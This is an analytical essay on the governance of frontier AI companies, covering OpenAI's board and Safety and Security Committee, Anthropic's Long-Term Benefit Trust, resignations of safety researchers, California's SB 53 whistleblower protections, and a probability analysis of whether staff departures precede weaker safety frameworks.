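The board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, which can demand extra safeguards or halt a release. Its power over the text of the Preparedness Framework is less clear. The 2025 version does not require the committee's consent for amendments, but OpenAI promised the committee "an effective approval right" over its safety and security measures for developing and deploying models in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). That right would surely cover a new framework, so the committee could probably block one. The details are in a contract that OpenAI has to show the Attorney General but not the public.

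Anthropic's board consults the trust before it approves a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), but the trustees cannot veto the wording. Their main power is indirect, since they can elect and remove the directors who vote on the change. They can, however, veto decisions that rest heavily on marginal risk.

### The crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he had his job back. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, three of the four directors who had voted to remove him, then lost their seats. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board.

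The board lost expertise as well as continuity. Toner worked on AI policy and Sutskever co-led the Superalignment team, while none of the three directors who remained or joined specialized in AI risk.

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework a month later. It gave the board the right to reverse the chief executive's decisions, but the directors had just used their much greater power to fire Altman, and the staff had undone it. Anyone who later considered overruling him about a release would have known that. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, the episode also started the company's effort to restructure, which eventually changed the board's powers again.

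### How the Safety and Security Committee changed

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Altman was a member, so he helped oversee his own decisions. Five employees also served on it: Aleksander Mądry, Lilian Weng, John Schulman, head of security Matt Knight and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Obsolete found that by April 2025 only Knight and Pachocki still had the same or similar posts.

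This finding shows how quickly OpenAI's senior safety staff changed, but it is a poor measure of turnover on the committee. In September 2024 OpenAI turned the SSC into a committee of directors, so the employees would have lost their seats even if they had kept their jobs. Altman left the committee at the same time, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI declined to comment to Obsolete on Altman's departure.

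The change made the committee more independent, and Kolter brought technical knowledge from outside the company. D'Angelo served on both versions, providing some continuity. But the committee lost the members who worked on safety every day. Mądry and Weng had both run the Preparedness team and could have told the directors why the 2023 framework included a given clause.

### What the attorneys general required

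OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control over the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, opened reviews, and OpenAI changed the plan. Under the new plan, the business would become a public benefit corporation, a company that has to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit, and the nonprofit would still control it.

In October 2025 both offices agreed not to object, on conditions set out in the California memorandum and in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The ones that matter most for the framework are:

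- Only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, and can halt a release even if the risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and sees the same information as its directors.
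- Within a year, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors must serve only on the nonprofit's board.

The committee's power to halt a release matters most if OpenAI weakens its framework. If the company raised a threshold so that a dangerous model no longer reached it, the committee could still stop that model. But it would have to notice the problem and be willing to act, whereas a threshold applies automatically once the company accepts that a model has crossed it.

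Neither attorney general required OpenAI to keep any particular provision of the framework or to report when it changes one. OpenAI must notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. It does require at least 21 days' notice before OpenAI changes its mission or moves its headquarters out of the state.

Reactions to the conditions were mixed. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organize opposition to the restructuring, saw "silver linings" in the committee's powers and the rule about the mission, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Not For Private Gain, the campaign Hedley worked on, called the mission rule a "critical foundational requirement". But Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory",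 because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The firing of Altman is a counterexample, though not a reassuring one.

A more practical weakness is that most of the nonprofit's directors can also be directors of the company, and so oversee themselves. California's remedy is yearly training in the duties they owe to each board, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

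Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the committee and the nonprofit's board in September 2026. OpenAI had announced the rewrite of its framework three weeks earlier, so he arrived in time to influence it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee is hard to judge that way because it meets in private.

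His appointment could satisfy Delaware's version of the separate-director condition if he stays off the company's board. In October 2025, California asked for a "current" director, so on a literal reading he would not count there.

### The trustees at Anthropic

Christiano had also been one of the first trustees of the LTBT, which Anthropic announced in September 2023. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose new trustees in consultation with Anthropic.

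| Trustee | Background | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | From 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Security research, head of RAND | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | International development | 2023 to about January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism charity | 2023 to about January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | From June 2025 |
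| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics, former head of the Federal Reserve | From July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | From October 2026 |

Matheny left to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left for a job in the US government. When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, the only trustees it could still consult were Shah, Bahl and Robinson, none of whom was an AI specialist.

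Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust apparently had three members again in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause. Cuéllar had been a trustee for about five weeks and Fontaine for about eight months. Only Shah was a trustee when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. To learn how the trust had understood it then, the other two would have had to ask him or a former trustee, or rely on the company.

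By October 2026 the trust had four members and one vacancy (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair. A former central banker may be better than a researcher at resisting pressure from a powerful company, but the trustees also have to judge whether a claim about marginal risk is sound. To do that they need technical advice, which would be of little use if it came only from the people making the claim.

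Cuéllar went directly from overseeing Anthropic's leaders to working for one of them, which raises a question about independence. He joined the trust on 21 January 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), and was a trustee through every revision in version 3 up to July. On 4 August, the company announced that he had stepped down to become its first chief global affairs officer. He now reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*).

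There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced his advice, or that anyone had discussed one with him before the summer. Trustees own no Anthropic stock, but a trustee can still hope to be hired. A waiting period between the two roles would have removed the doubt about his advice.

Stubbs has a much weaker connection. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he had helped get Harvard's arts and sciences faculty access to AI models, including Anthropic's Claude. That work gives him no obvious financial interest in the company.

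### Who controls Anthropic's board?

Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and this happened early. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates the majority to 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan became a director. Version 3.0 had come out seven weeks earlier, so the board that dropped the promise to pause did not yet have a trust-elected majority.

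The majority was also short-lived in practice. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors the trust had elected, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The vacancy left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie. At least the July revision of the policy went through this six-member board. If all the trust's directors had opposed it, Amodei could still have passed it with the other two stockholder-elected directors.

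Anthropic disclosed more about who controls the company when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the rules governing the trust were undisclosed. Four days later, on 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which confirms that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The filing also describes a single share, held by the seven co-founders through a company they own, with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. The co-founders can use this share to elect the remaining directors.

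Jared Kaplan, who is probably still the Responsible Scaling Officer, is one of those founders, so he shares control of the company with Amodei, the chief executive whose decisions he is supposed to check. This probably makes him harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but it also ties him more closely to Amodei.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees support them. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, and the trust to take over only once enough of them have left. On this reading, if several founders left, the company would lose people who remember why it adopted its policy, while the trust, which has only one member from 2023, would gain power.

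Directors at Anthropic also have a less strict legal duty than those at OpenAI. Even on questions of safety, they must balance the public benefit against the interests of stockholders and of people the company affects. The stockholders have become more varied since the offering in November, when Broadcom bought about $1 billion of stock and Google about $10 billion (Zinner 2026, in *Anthropic After the IPO*). Both supply Anthropic with computing and could lose business if it paused. But most of Anthropic's strategic partners hold shares without votes, so they would have to persuade the directors rather than outvote them.

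### Has any of these bodies refused a revision?

Under Anthropic's rules, the board must have approved all nine versions of the RSP after consulting the trust. The trustees' advice is not public. They may have asked for the veto over marginal-risk decisions in version 3.0, or for the power they gained in April 2026 to request outside reviews, but Anthropic may equally have offered both.

The California memorandum describes the approval right of OpenAI's SSC as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. If that is accurate, the committee may in effect have approved the April 2025 framework, including its weaker commitments. In November 2025 the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, and he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. His refusal does not indicate whether, or how often, the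 committee has intervened.

The lack of any known board intervention is slightly better evidence about releases than about framework revisions. Outsiders would be more likely to notice a halted release, at least if the company had already announced a date or customers were waiting for the model. If a board rejected a draft framework, the old version would stay in force, and if it demanded changes, they would appear in the final text without attribution. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether a director delayed OpenAI's 2025 revision by a month.

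The empty seat on Anthropic's board is different because the trust had the power to fill it and had not done so after about five months, which is evidence of inaction and not just secrecy. The trust may have been searching for a candidate throughout, and it was short of members itself for most of that time. But in the meantime it went without the board majority that was supposed to be its main check on the company.

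## How much do departing researchers' claims prove?

Departing researchers' claims rarely prove that a company broke its own safety rules, mostly because few of these researchers say it did. Jan Leike, Miles Brundage, Jacob Coxon and David Robinson made the best-known resignation statements at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2024 and 2026. Only Leike's is relevant to a specific promise that OpenAI seems to have broken, and other people supplied the details. The other three are broader judgments about whether the companies are ready or careful enough. They may well be right, but they are better evidence of the danger than of a broken rule.

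### Weighing a claim

Suppose an evaluator leaves the developer of Heron, the invented model that is good at biology. The developer's framework requires an outside laboratory to attack Heron's safeguards for thirty days before release. The evaluator might say any of these things:

- The company released Heron after only ten days of outside testing.
- Thirty days is too short to find the serious flaws.
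- The company's leaders no longer care about safety.

The claim about ten days is the only allegation of a breach. The complaint that thirty days is too short is a criticism of the policy, which the company may be following perfectly. The remark about the leaders expresses a loss of trust. If true, it might matter more than the other two, since leaders who don't care will eventually find a way around their rules. But nobody can check it against the text of a framework.

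This sorting shows what each claim would prove if it were true. Knowing what the evaluator saw helps in judging whether it is true. Someone who scheduled the outside tests knows how long they lasted, but someone in another department may have heard a rumor. It also helps if the claim is specific enough to confirm or refute with a document, such as the laboratory's invoices in this case.

The company's reply matters too. "The laboratory worked for thirty-one days" is a denial. A vague reply such as "we take safety very seriously" doesn't deny the claim, but it isn't an admission either, because the company may have legal reasons to say so little. Finally, the evaluator may own shares in the company, work for a competitor or have a grudge. People with grudges often tell the truth, so these are reasons to look harder for documents rather than to dismiss the claim.

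The statements in the table are harder to check than Steven Adler's complaint about OpenAI's testing of fine-tuned models. His was unusually easy to check because he cited a specific promise, and anyone could look for the results in the company's published reports.

| Who | Main claim | Kind of claim | What would help to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, 2024 | Safety lost out to products | Loss of trust, with a possible breach | Records of Superalignment's computing power |
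| Brundage, 2024 | No AI company is ready for AGI | Criticism of preparations | An agreed meaning of "ready" |
| Coxon, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic are racing irresponsibly | Loss of trust | Research plans and schedules |
| Robinson, 2026 | Trial and error is too dangerous for powerful AI | Criticism of policy and culture | Incident records and launch timetables |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | OpenAI put its corporate interests before safety when it dismissed them | Loss of trust, with possible retaliation | Their messages and the rules on sharing information |

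### Leike and the missing computing power

When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership over its core priorities until they reached a "breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, a problem he saw directly as joint head of Superalignment. But teams in a fast-growing AI company often compete for processors, so his remark does not prove that OpenAI had broken a promise.

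A few days later, anonymous sources made the complaint much more specific, telling Fortune that Superalignment had never received its promised 20%. Some of them may have been Leike's colleagues, so their accounts may not be independent of his.

The promise was so vague that OpenAI could argue most of the computing power was due in later years, and that it had not yet broken the promise when Leike left after ten months. That argument became much weaker once the company disbanded the team that was supposed to receive the rest. OpenAI could probably settle the matter by publishing how much computing power the team got, but it does not seem to have done so. Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do, but he did not address the computing power.

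Leike had incentives both to criticize OpenAI and to stay silent. Under OpenAI's exit terms at the time, he could have lost shares for criticizing the company, which counts in favor of his sincerity. But eleven days after he criticized it, he announced that he was joining Anthropic, a competitor.

On this evidence, OpenAI probably gave this research much less than it had pledged. But the pledge was not part of the Preparedness Framework, so failing to keep it would not show that the company had broken the framework.

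### Brundage's milder claim

Brundage did not present his statement that no leading AI company was ready for AGI as an accusation. He added that he did not think it was controversial among OpenAI's leaders, and that being ready now was a different question from being on track to be ready in time. A company can be unprepared for a technology that does not exist yet without having broken any promise.

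As OpenAI's adviser on AGI readiness, he was well placed to judge. He also had a reason to be polite, because OpenAI had, by his account, offered to support his later work.

Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, covered Brundage's exit together with another former researcher's allegation that OpenAI had broken copyright law. Meyer wrote that both raised serious questions about the company's methods and culture. The copyright allegation certainly did, but Brundage's departure raised them mainly because so many others had left before him. A reader could easily think that he had accused the company of something.

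His remarks about publishing are more useful as evidence. He thought some review of employees' research was reasonable, but wrote that the constraints had become too much for him. Two months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on AGI risks. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what it considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

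So two people who worked on related questions described a similar obstacle from experience. Their accounts are stronger evidence than Kokotajlo's suspicion, voiced in the same interview, that others who had resigned shared his worries about AGI. He admitted he could not speak for all of them.

### Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post quoted in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Coxon saw directly how the two companies build models, but he probably saw less of how they decide whether a model is safe to release. Leike left for a competitor, but Coxon was leaving the industry, according to AFP's *‘They’re playing with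 our lives’* (2026).

Later events partly support Coxon. In November Anthropic announced that it had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, which fits his description of where the race was heading. But it also delayed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, which fits "racing straight" less well. He might reasonably answer that six weeks is very little.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hopkins considers this endorsement more important than the resignation, and is probably right, because Hubinger was staying at Anthropic and so had good reason to defend it and no obvious grievance. However, Hopkins's title calls Hubinger Coxon's "safety chief," which overstates his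 role, since the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for Anthropic's safety framework. Hopkins also emphasizes that nobody at Anthropic denied the accusation, but this is weak evidence because a company has little to gain from arguing with a post with 104 million views.

Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later. Published descriptions of his job vary a little. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes him as the person who wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch article, more cautiously describes him as someone who says he led the writing.

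Robinson's role affected what he could have seen. Josh Marshall writes in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* that Robinson was neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and that his team explained the model builders' work to the public. He would have known what the evaluators told him and how much time everyone had before a launch, but he would have depended on others to know whether a test was any good.

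Robinson argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI works by trial and error, that this guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He gave the Hugging Face breach as an example, and wanted AI companies to take the kind of precautions that nuclear plants do. OpenAI itself had disclosed the breach, so readers can assess this argument without having to trust Robinson.

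Robinson's testimony matters more for the claim that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next, leaving too little time for care. He led 12 of these reports, so he could presumably say which one the company rushed and what it left out, but he doesn't in the quoted passages. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, which could be true even if everything Robinson wrote is right.

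Robinson does not seem to hold a grudge. Bloomberg quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices. Marshall finds him more credible because he joined in 2023 skeptical of both AI's promise and its catastrophic risks, then changed his mind about the risks. Marshall also suspects that anyone who works at a company for three years will absorb some of its assumptions. Both points seem fair, but they concern how Robinson reached his opinion more than whether it is correct.

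### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, before Robinson's essay appeared on 3 October. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that an internal investigation had found they mishandled sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside AI safety organization. The dismissals have no known connection to Robinson's resignation.

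A week later both sides gave public accounts, which Chan (2026) summarized for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not say what the information was.

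Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He objected that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to an open letter from the three, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. Much less is public about Wang's case, and the three may not have been fired for the same reasons.

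These accounts disagree more about motive than about events. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to do a job well, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. Balesni knows what he shared but can only infer why executives dismissed him, and OpenAI, which knows its reasons, has an obvious interest in denying the motive he infers.

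The messages to METR, the text of the policy and the terms of METR's access would show whether anyone broke a rule. Determining whether the rule was the real reason for the firings would also require knowing how OpenAI treated other employees who made similar mistakes. None of this appears to be public. The number of news reports adds little evidence, since ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), for example, is the same Associated Press story.

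The three also wrote that they feared the communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Dent (2026) emphasized this point in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Secrecy about the grounds for the dismissals makes such discouragement more likely. A colleague who doesn't know why OpenAI fired Korbak can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are safe, and may have fewer of them. OpenAI could reduce this effect by telling its remaining staff exactly what they may share, without discussing the three cases.

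### Why some people say too little and others get too much attention

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. The company then released most former employees from the terms.

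Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some agreements. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer at the time, said in July 2024 that the company would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. Three months later, in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised not to impose such terms in a way that discouraged people from raising safety concerns publicly.

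These changes did not remove the other reasons for silence. A former employee who owns shares may lose money if criticism lowers their price, and duties of confidentiality usually continue after the job ends. Confidentiality also distorts what people do say. An evaluator who knows of a breach but isn't allowed to reveal the test results might say only that the leaders don't care about safety. So a vague statement is sometimes based on specific knowledge, but readers can't assume this, because someone who knows nothing specific could say the same thing.

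Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised this problem in June 2024 in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who were still at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to do four things:

- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- provide an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organization;
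- let employees discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not punish people who reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories did not accuse any company of breaking a particular safety rule. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes the "whiplash" many OpenAI employees felt as a nonprofit founded out of fear of AI turned into a company that prioritized speed. That change would explain a loss of trust even if nobody had broken a promise. They might still have known of breaches they could not mention.

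Other biases make departures look more significant than they are. People who feel badly treated have more reason to speak, and dramatic resignations attract readers. According to Marshall, Robinson himself noted that publicly resigning over AI safety had become something of a cliché.

Employees who are satisfied, or who are worried but think they can still help, rarely make the news. They have their own sources of bias, such as salaries, shares and friendships. Many also need their employer's permission to speak to a reporter, so the few quoted are not a fair sample.

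### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, and may not punish them for reporting either. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report.

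The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, so an employee who reports a breach can qualify for protection. At OpenAI this may apply only to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for legal purposes. An employee who reported that the company broke a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework might have to show that the breach created a serious danger.

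The report must go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. These provisions do not protect someone who goes to a newspaper or posts on X. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list either, so the provisions probably would not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, even though those were part of his work. If an employee shows that a report to one of the listed recipients contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

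SB 53 grants part of what the *Right to Warn* signatories wanted. *Right to Warn* argued that ordinary whistleblower laws concern illegal acts, while many of the risks it raised were not illegal. SB 53 now protects reports of some dangers that break no law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. It does not give employees a right to go public when those routes fail. Someone who complains that a policy is too weak, or that the leaders can't be trusted, will often have to rely on the company to tolerate the complaint.

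### Leave or stay?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, urges employees who put safety first to quit. Bengio (2026) argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with getting the next model ready to ship. He quotes Coxon on the colleagues who stayed. According to Coxon, many of them had accepted the race and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible.

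That is how someone who left sees those who remained, and some of them would surely describe themselves differently. Bengio's account of his own career is better evidence. He writes that he used to play down the risks of AI because he needed to believe in the work he loved. His account is a good reason not to treat safety staff staying at OpenAI or Anthropic as proof that all is well, though it does not show that they are deceiving themselves.

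Bengio has an interest too, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI, and wants people to work on it. He says so openly, and he concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public.

Hubinger's case shows another advantage of staying, since he could agree with Coxon in public and still work on the problem at Anthropic. Paul Christiano did the opposite of what Bengio recommends, joining OpenAI's board in September although he thought the industry was not on track to control the risks.

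Whether it is better to stay or leave probably depends on what a person can still influence. An evaluator whose findings can delay a release loses that influence by leaving, and the successor may be less careful. Leaving matters much less for a researcher whose warnings nobody acts on, and who may be able to speak more freely outside the company.

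## Do departures cause weaker commitments, or follow from them?

Outsiders can't yet tell whether departures cause weaker commitments or follow from them. They can see when a company published a framework, but not when it decided what the framework would contain. But the best-documented cases are evidence against the simplest explanation, that a safety leader leaves and the company then loosens the rules that person had defended.

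### Four explanations

Suppose Heron's developer loses its head of evaluations in June and publishes a new framework in August that omits the old promise of thirty days of outside testing. At least four histories could explain those two events.

One possible explanation is that the departure removed an obstacle to the change. On this account, the head of evaluations had blocked it for a year, and the company made it once nobody of the same standing objected. If so, drafts from before June should still contain the thirty-day commitment, and companies that keep their safety leaders should weaken their frameworks less often than companies that lose them.

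Another possible explanation is that the head of evaluations read a draft in the spring, lost the argument over it and resigned as a result. If so, drafts from before June should already lack the thirty-day period, and the company would have dropped it whoever held the job. People with access to drafts should also be more likely to leave than people without it.

A common cause, such as a rival's new model or a coming share offering, may instead have led the company to cut testing and made the testers' jobs less attractive. If so, departures should extend well beyond the safety staff, and other companies under the same pressure should loosen similar rules even if their safety leaders stay.

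Finally, the timing could be coincidence. A company that often loses safety leaders and often revises its framework will sometimes do both in the same summer. If so, departures should come before stricter revisions about as often as they come before weaker ones.

These explanations can be true together. A company under pressure from a rival might propose a weaker clause, lose the person who objected, and then weaken the clause further because nobody is left to object.

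### Why the order of events does not settle it

Under both lost resistance and early exit, the person resigns before the company publishes the weaker policy. They differ in whether the company had already written the weaker clause when the person decided to leave, but the dates of the drafting and the decision are usually not public.

Drafting can start long before publication. OpenAI said on 7 February 2025 that it was revising its framework, 67 days before the new one came out. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, had pushed for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which he posted the day the policy was published, he mentions a fair amount of discussion, particularly inside the company, about whether the new roadmap would motivate people as strongly as the old commitments. Some employees therefore knew what was coming and could have acted on it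 before the public knew. Anthropic's staff also received a new policy on reporting violations in February 2026, weeks before the company posted it publicly on 24 March.

The date of a resignation also doesn't show when the person decided to leave. Someone may decide in January but stay until April to finish a project or receive some shares.

The table shows the most recent earlier change among the people known to run each framework. It leaves out Anthropic's four small updates from April to July 2026. It also leaves out Meta, xAI and Microsoft because they disclose too little about who runs their frameworks.

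| Revision | Date | Nearest earlier leadership change | Gap in days | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Kaplan succeeds McCandlish, announced with the text | 0 | Mixed, with a wider escape clause |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Kaplan's appointment | 167 | Mixed |
| OpenAI's second framework | 15 April 2025 | Candela steps down, about 24 March | About 22 | Mixed, with several weaker promises |
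| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Kaplan's appointment | 211 | Weaker |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Kaplan's appointment | 497 | Mixed, without the promise to pause |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.1 | February 2025 to April 2026 | None known | Not applicable | Mostly stricter |
| OpenAI's planned framework | Announced 18 August 2026 | Scandinaro's job ends, late July | About 18 | Unknown |

The gap of zero mainly reflects how Anthropic made the announcement, so it is weaker evidence of a link than it appears in the table. AI Productivity, a website that summarized the 2024 policy, reported that the company was also hiring a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the daily work. Anthropic had just found four shortfalls in its first year under the policy. Such shortfalls give a company an obvious reason to change both the rules and the people who carry them out, so they could be a fairly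 innocent common cause.

The 497-day gap depends on which posts are counted. Anthropic's trustees also oversee the policy, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined them on 21 January 2026, 34 days before version 3.0. Someone looking for a pattern could use the officer for the 2024 revision and the trustees for the 2026 one, and find a recent change both times. The only way to prevent this is to choose the posts before looking at the dates.

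### How often would this happen by chance?

If a company has four changes in safety leadership a year, at random times and independently of each other, a three-month period will contain one change on average. The chance that a given three months contains none is e^(−1), or about 37%, so the chance that it contains at least one is about 63%.

Suppose the company has published three weaker frameworks, and a safety leader left in the three months before each. This would happen by chance about 25% of the time (0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63). Even if departures caused weaker frameworks and an exit was certain to come before each one, this record would be only four times as likely as it is by chance. A reader who had thought the causal account and coincidence equally likely should therefore now give the causal account at most 80%, and a reader who had given it 10% should move to at most about 31%.

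The factor can be at most four, and realistic figures are lower. Someone who believes that departures matter would probably not expect one before every weaker framework. If they expected one 80% of the time, the factor would drop to about two. Widening the window to nine months would lower it even more, since the chance of at least one leadership change in that time is about 95%. The factor also measures only the evidence against coincidence. Lost resistance, early exit and a common cause all predict exits near revisions, so even a perfect record would not distinguish between them.

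OpenAI's actual numbers are close to the invented ones. Eleven people left or moved out of its leading safety posts between January 2024 and November 2026, a rate of 3.8 a year: Sutskever, Leike, Mądry, Schulman, Brundage, Weng, Candela, Achiam, Heidecke, Agarwal and Scandinaro. The same formula gives a 61% chance of an exit in the three months before any one revision, and a 23% chance of an exit in the three months before each of three revisions.

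But the formula assumes that exits are scattered at random, and these were clustered. Three happened in July 2026, and none between April 2025 and January 2026. Clustering leaves longer periods in which a revision would have no recent exit before it. In the extreme case, a company that lost all four people in the same week every year would have had a recent exit during only three months out of twelve. The chance that a revision followed a recent exit would then be 25% for one revision and less than 2% for all three.

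A simple way to allow for this is to count the months that either contained an exit or came within two months after one, which make up 18 of the 35 months in the period. This counts Achiam's exit from February 2026, when his team ended, rather than from his resignation in July. The chance that one revision would fall in those months by coincidence is about 51%, and the chance that all three would is about 14%. If all three did, that would favor a causal account over coincidence by a factor of about seven rather than four.

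Clustering makes coincidence less plausible, and it supports a common cause more than any other explanation. People who leave in the same month often leave for the same reason, such as a reorganization. CTech, an Israeli technology site, listed the exits of Heidecke and the ethics chief alongside those of two business executives. Revisions can also cluster, and three issued by one company in the ten weeks after a bad month count as one coincidence or one piece of evidence, not three.

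These estimates overstate the evidence for the causal account, because they assume three revisions and OpenAI has published only one, in April 2025. An exit came shortly before that revision, which favors a causal account by a factor of two at most. If safety leadership changes four times a year, reaching a factor of about 25 would require seven revisions in a row that weaken the policy, each shortly after an exit. At OpenAI's present pace of revision, that would take about two decades.

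Anthropic's record provides even less evidence. The company has changed its officer once in 38 months. If the timing of revisions were unrelated to that change, any given revision would have about an 8% chance of falling soon after it, but the chance that at least one of the eight revisions would do so is a little under half.

These calculations also leave out revisions that made a framework stricter. If departures were just as common before those revisions, they would predict that a framework is about to change, but not that it is about to become weaker.

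### Candela, Kaplan and Astra

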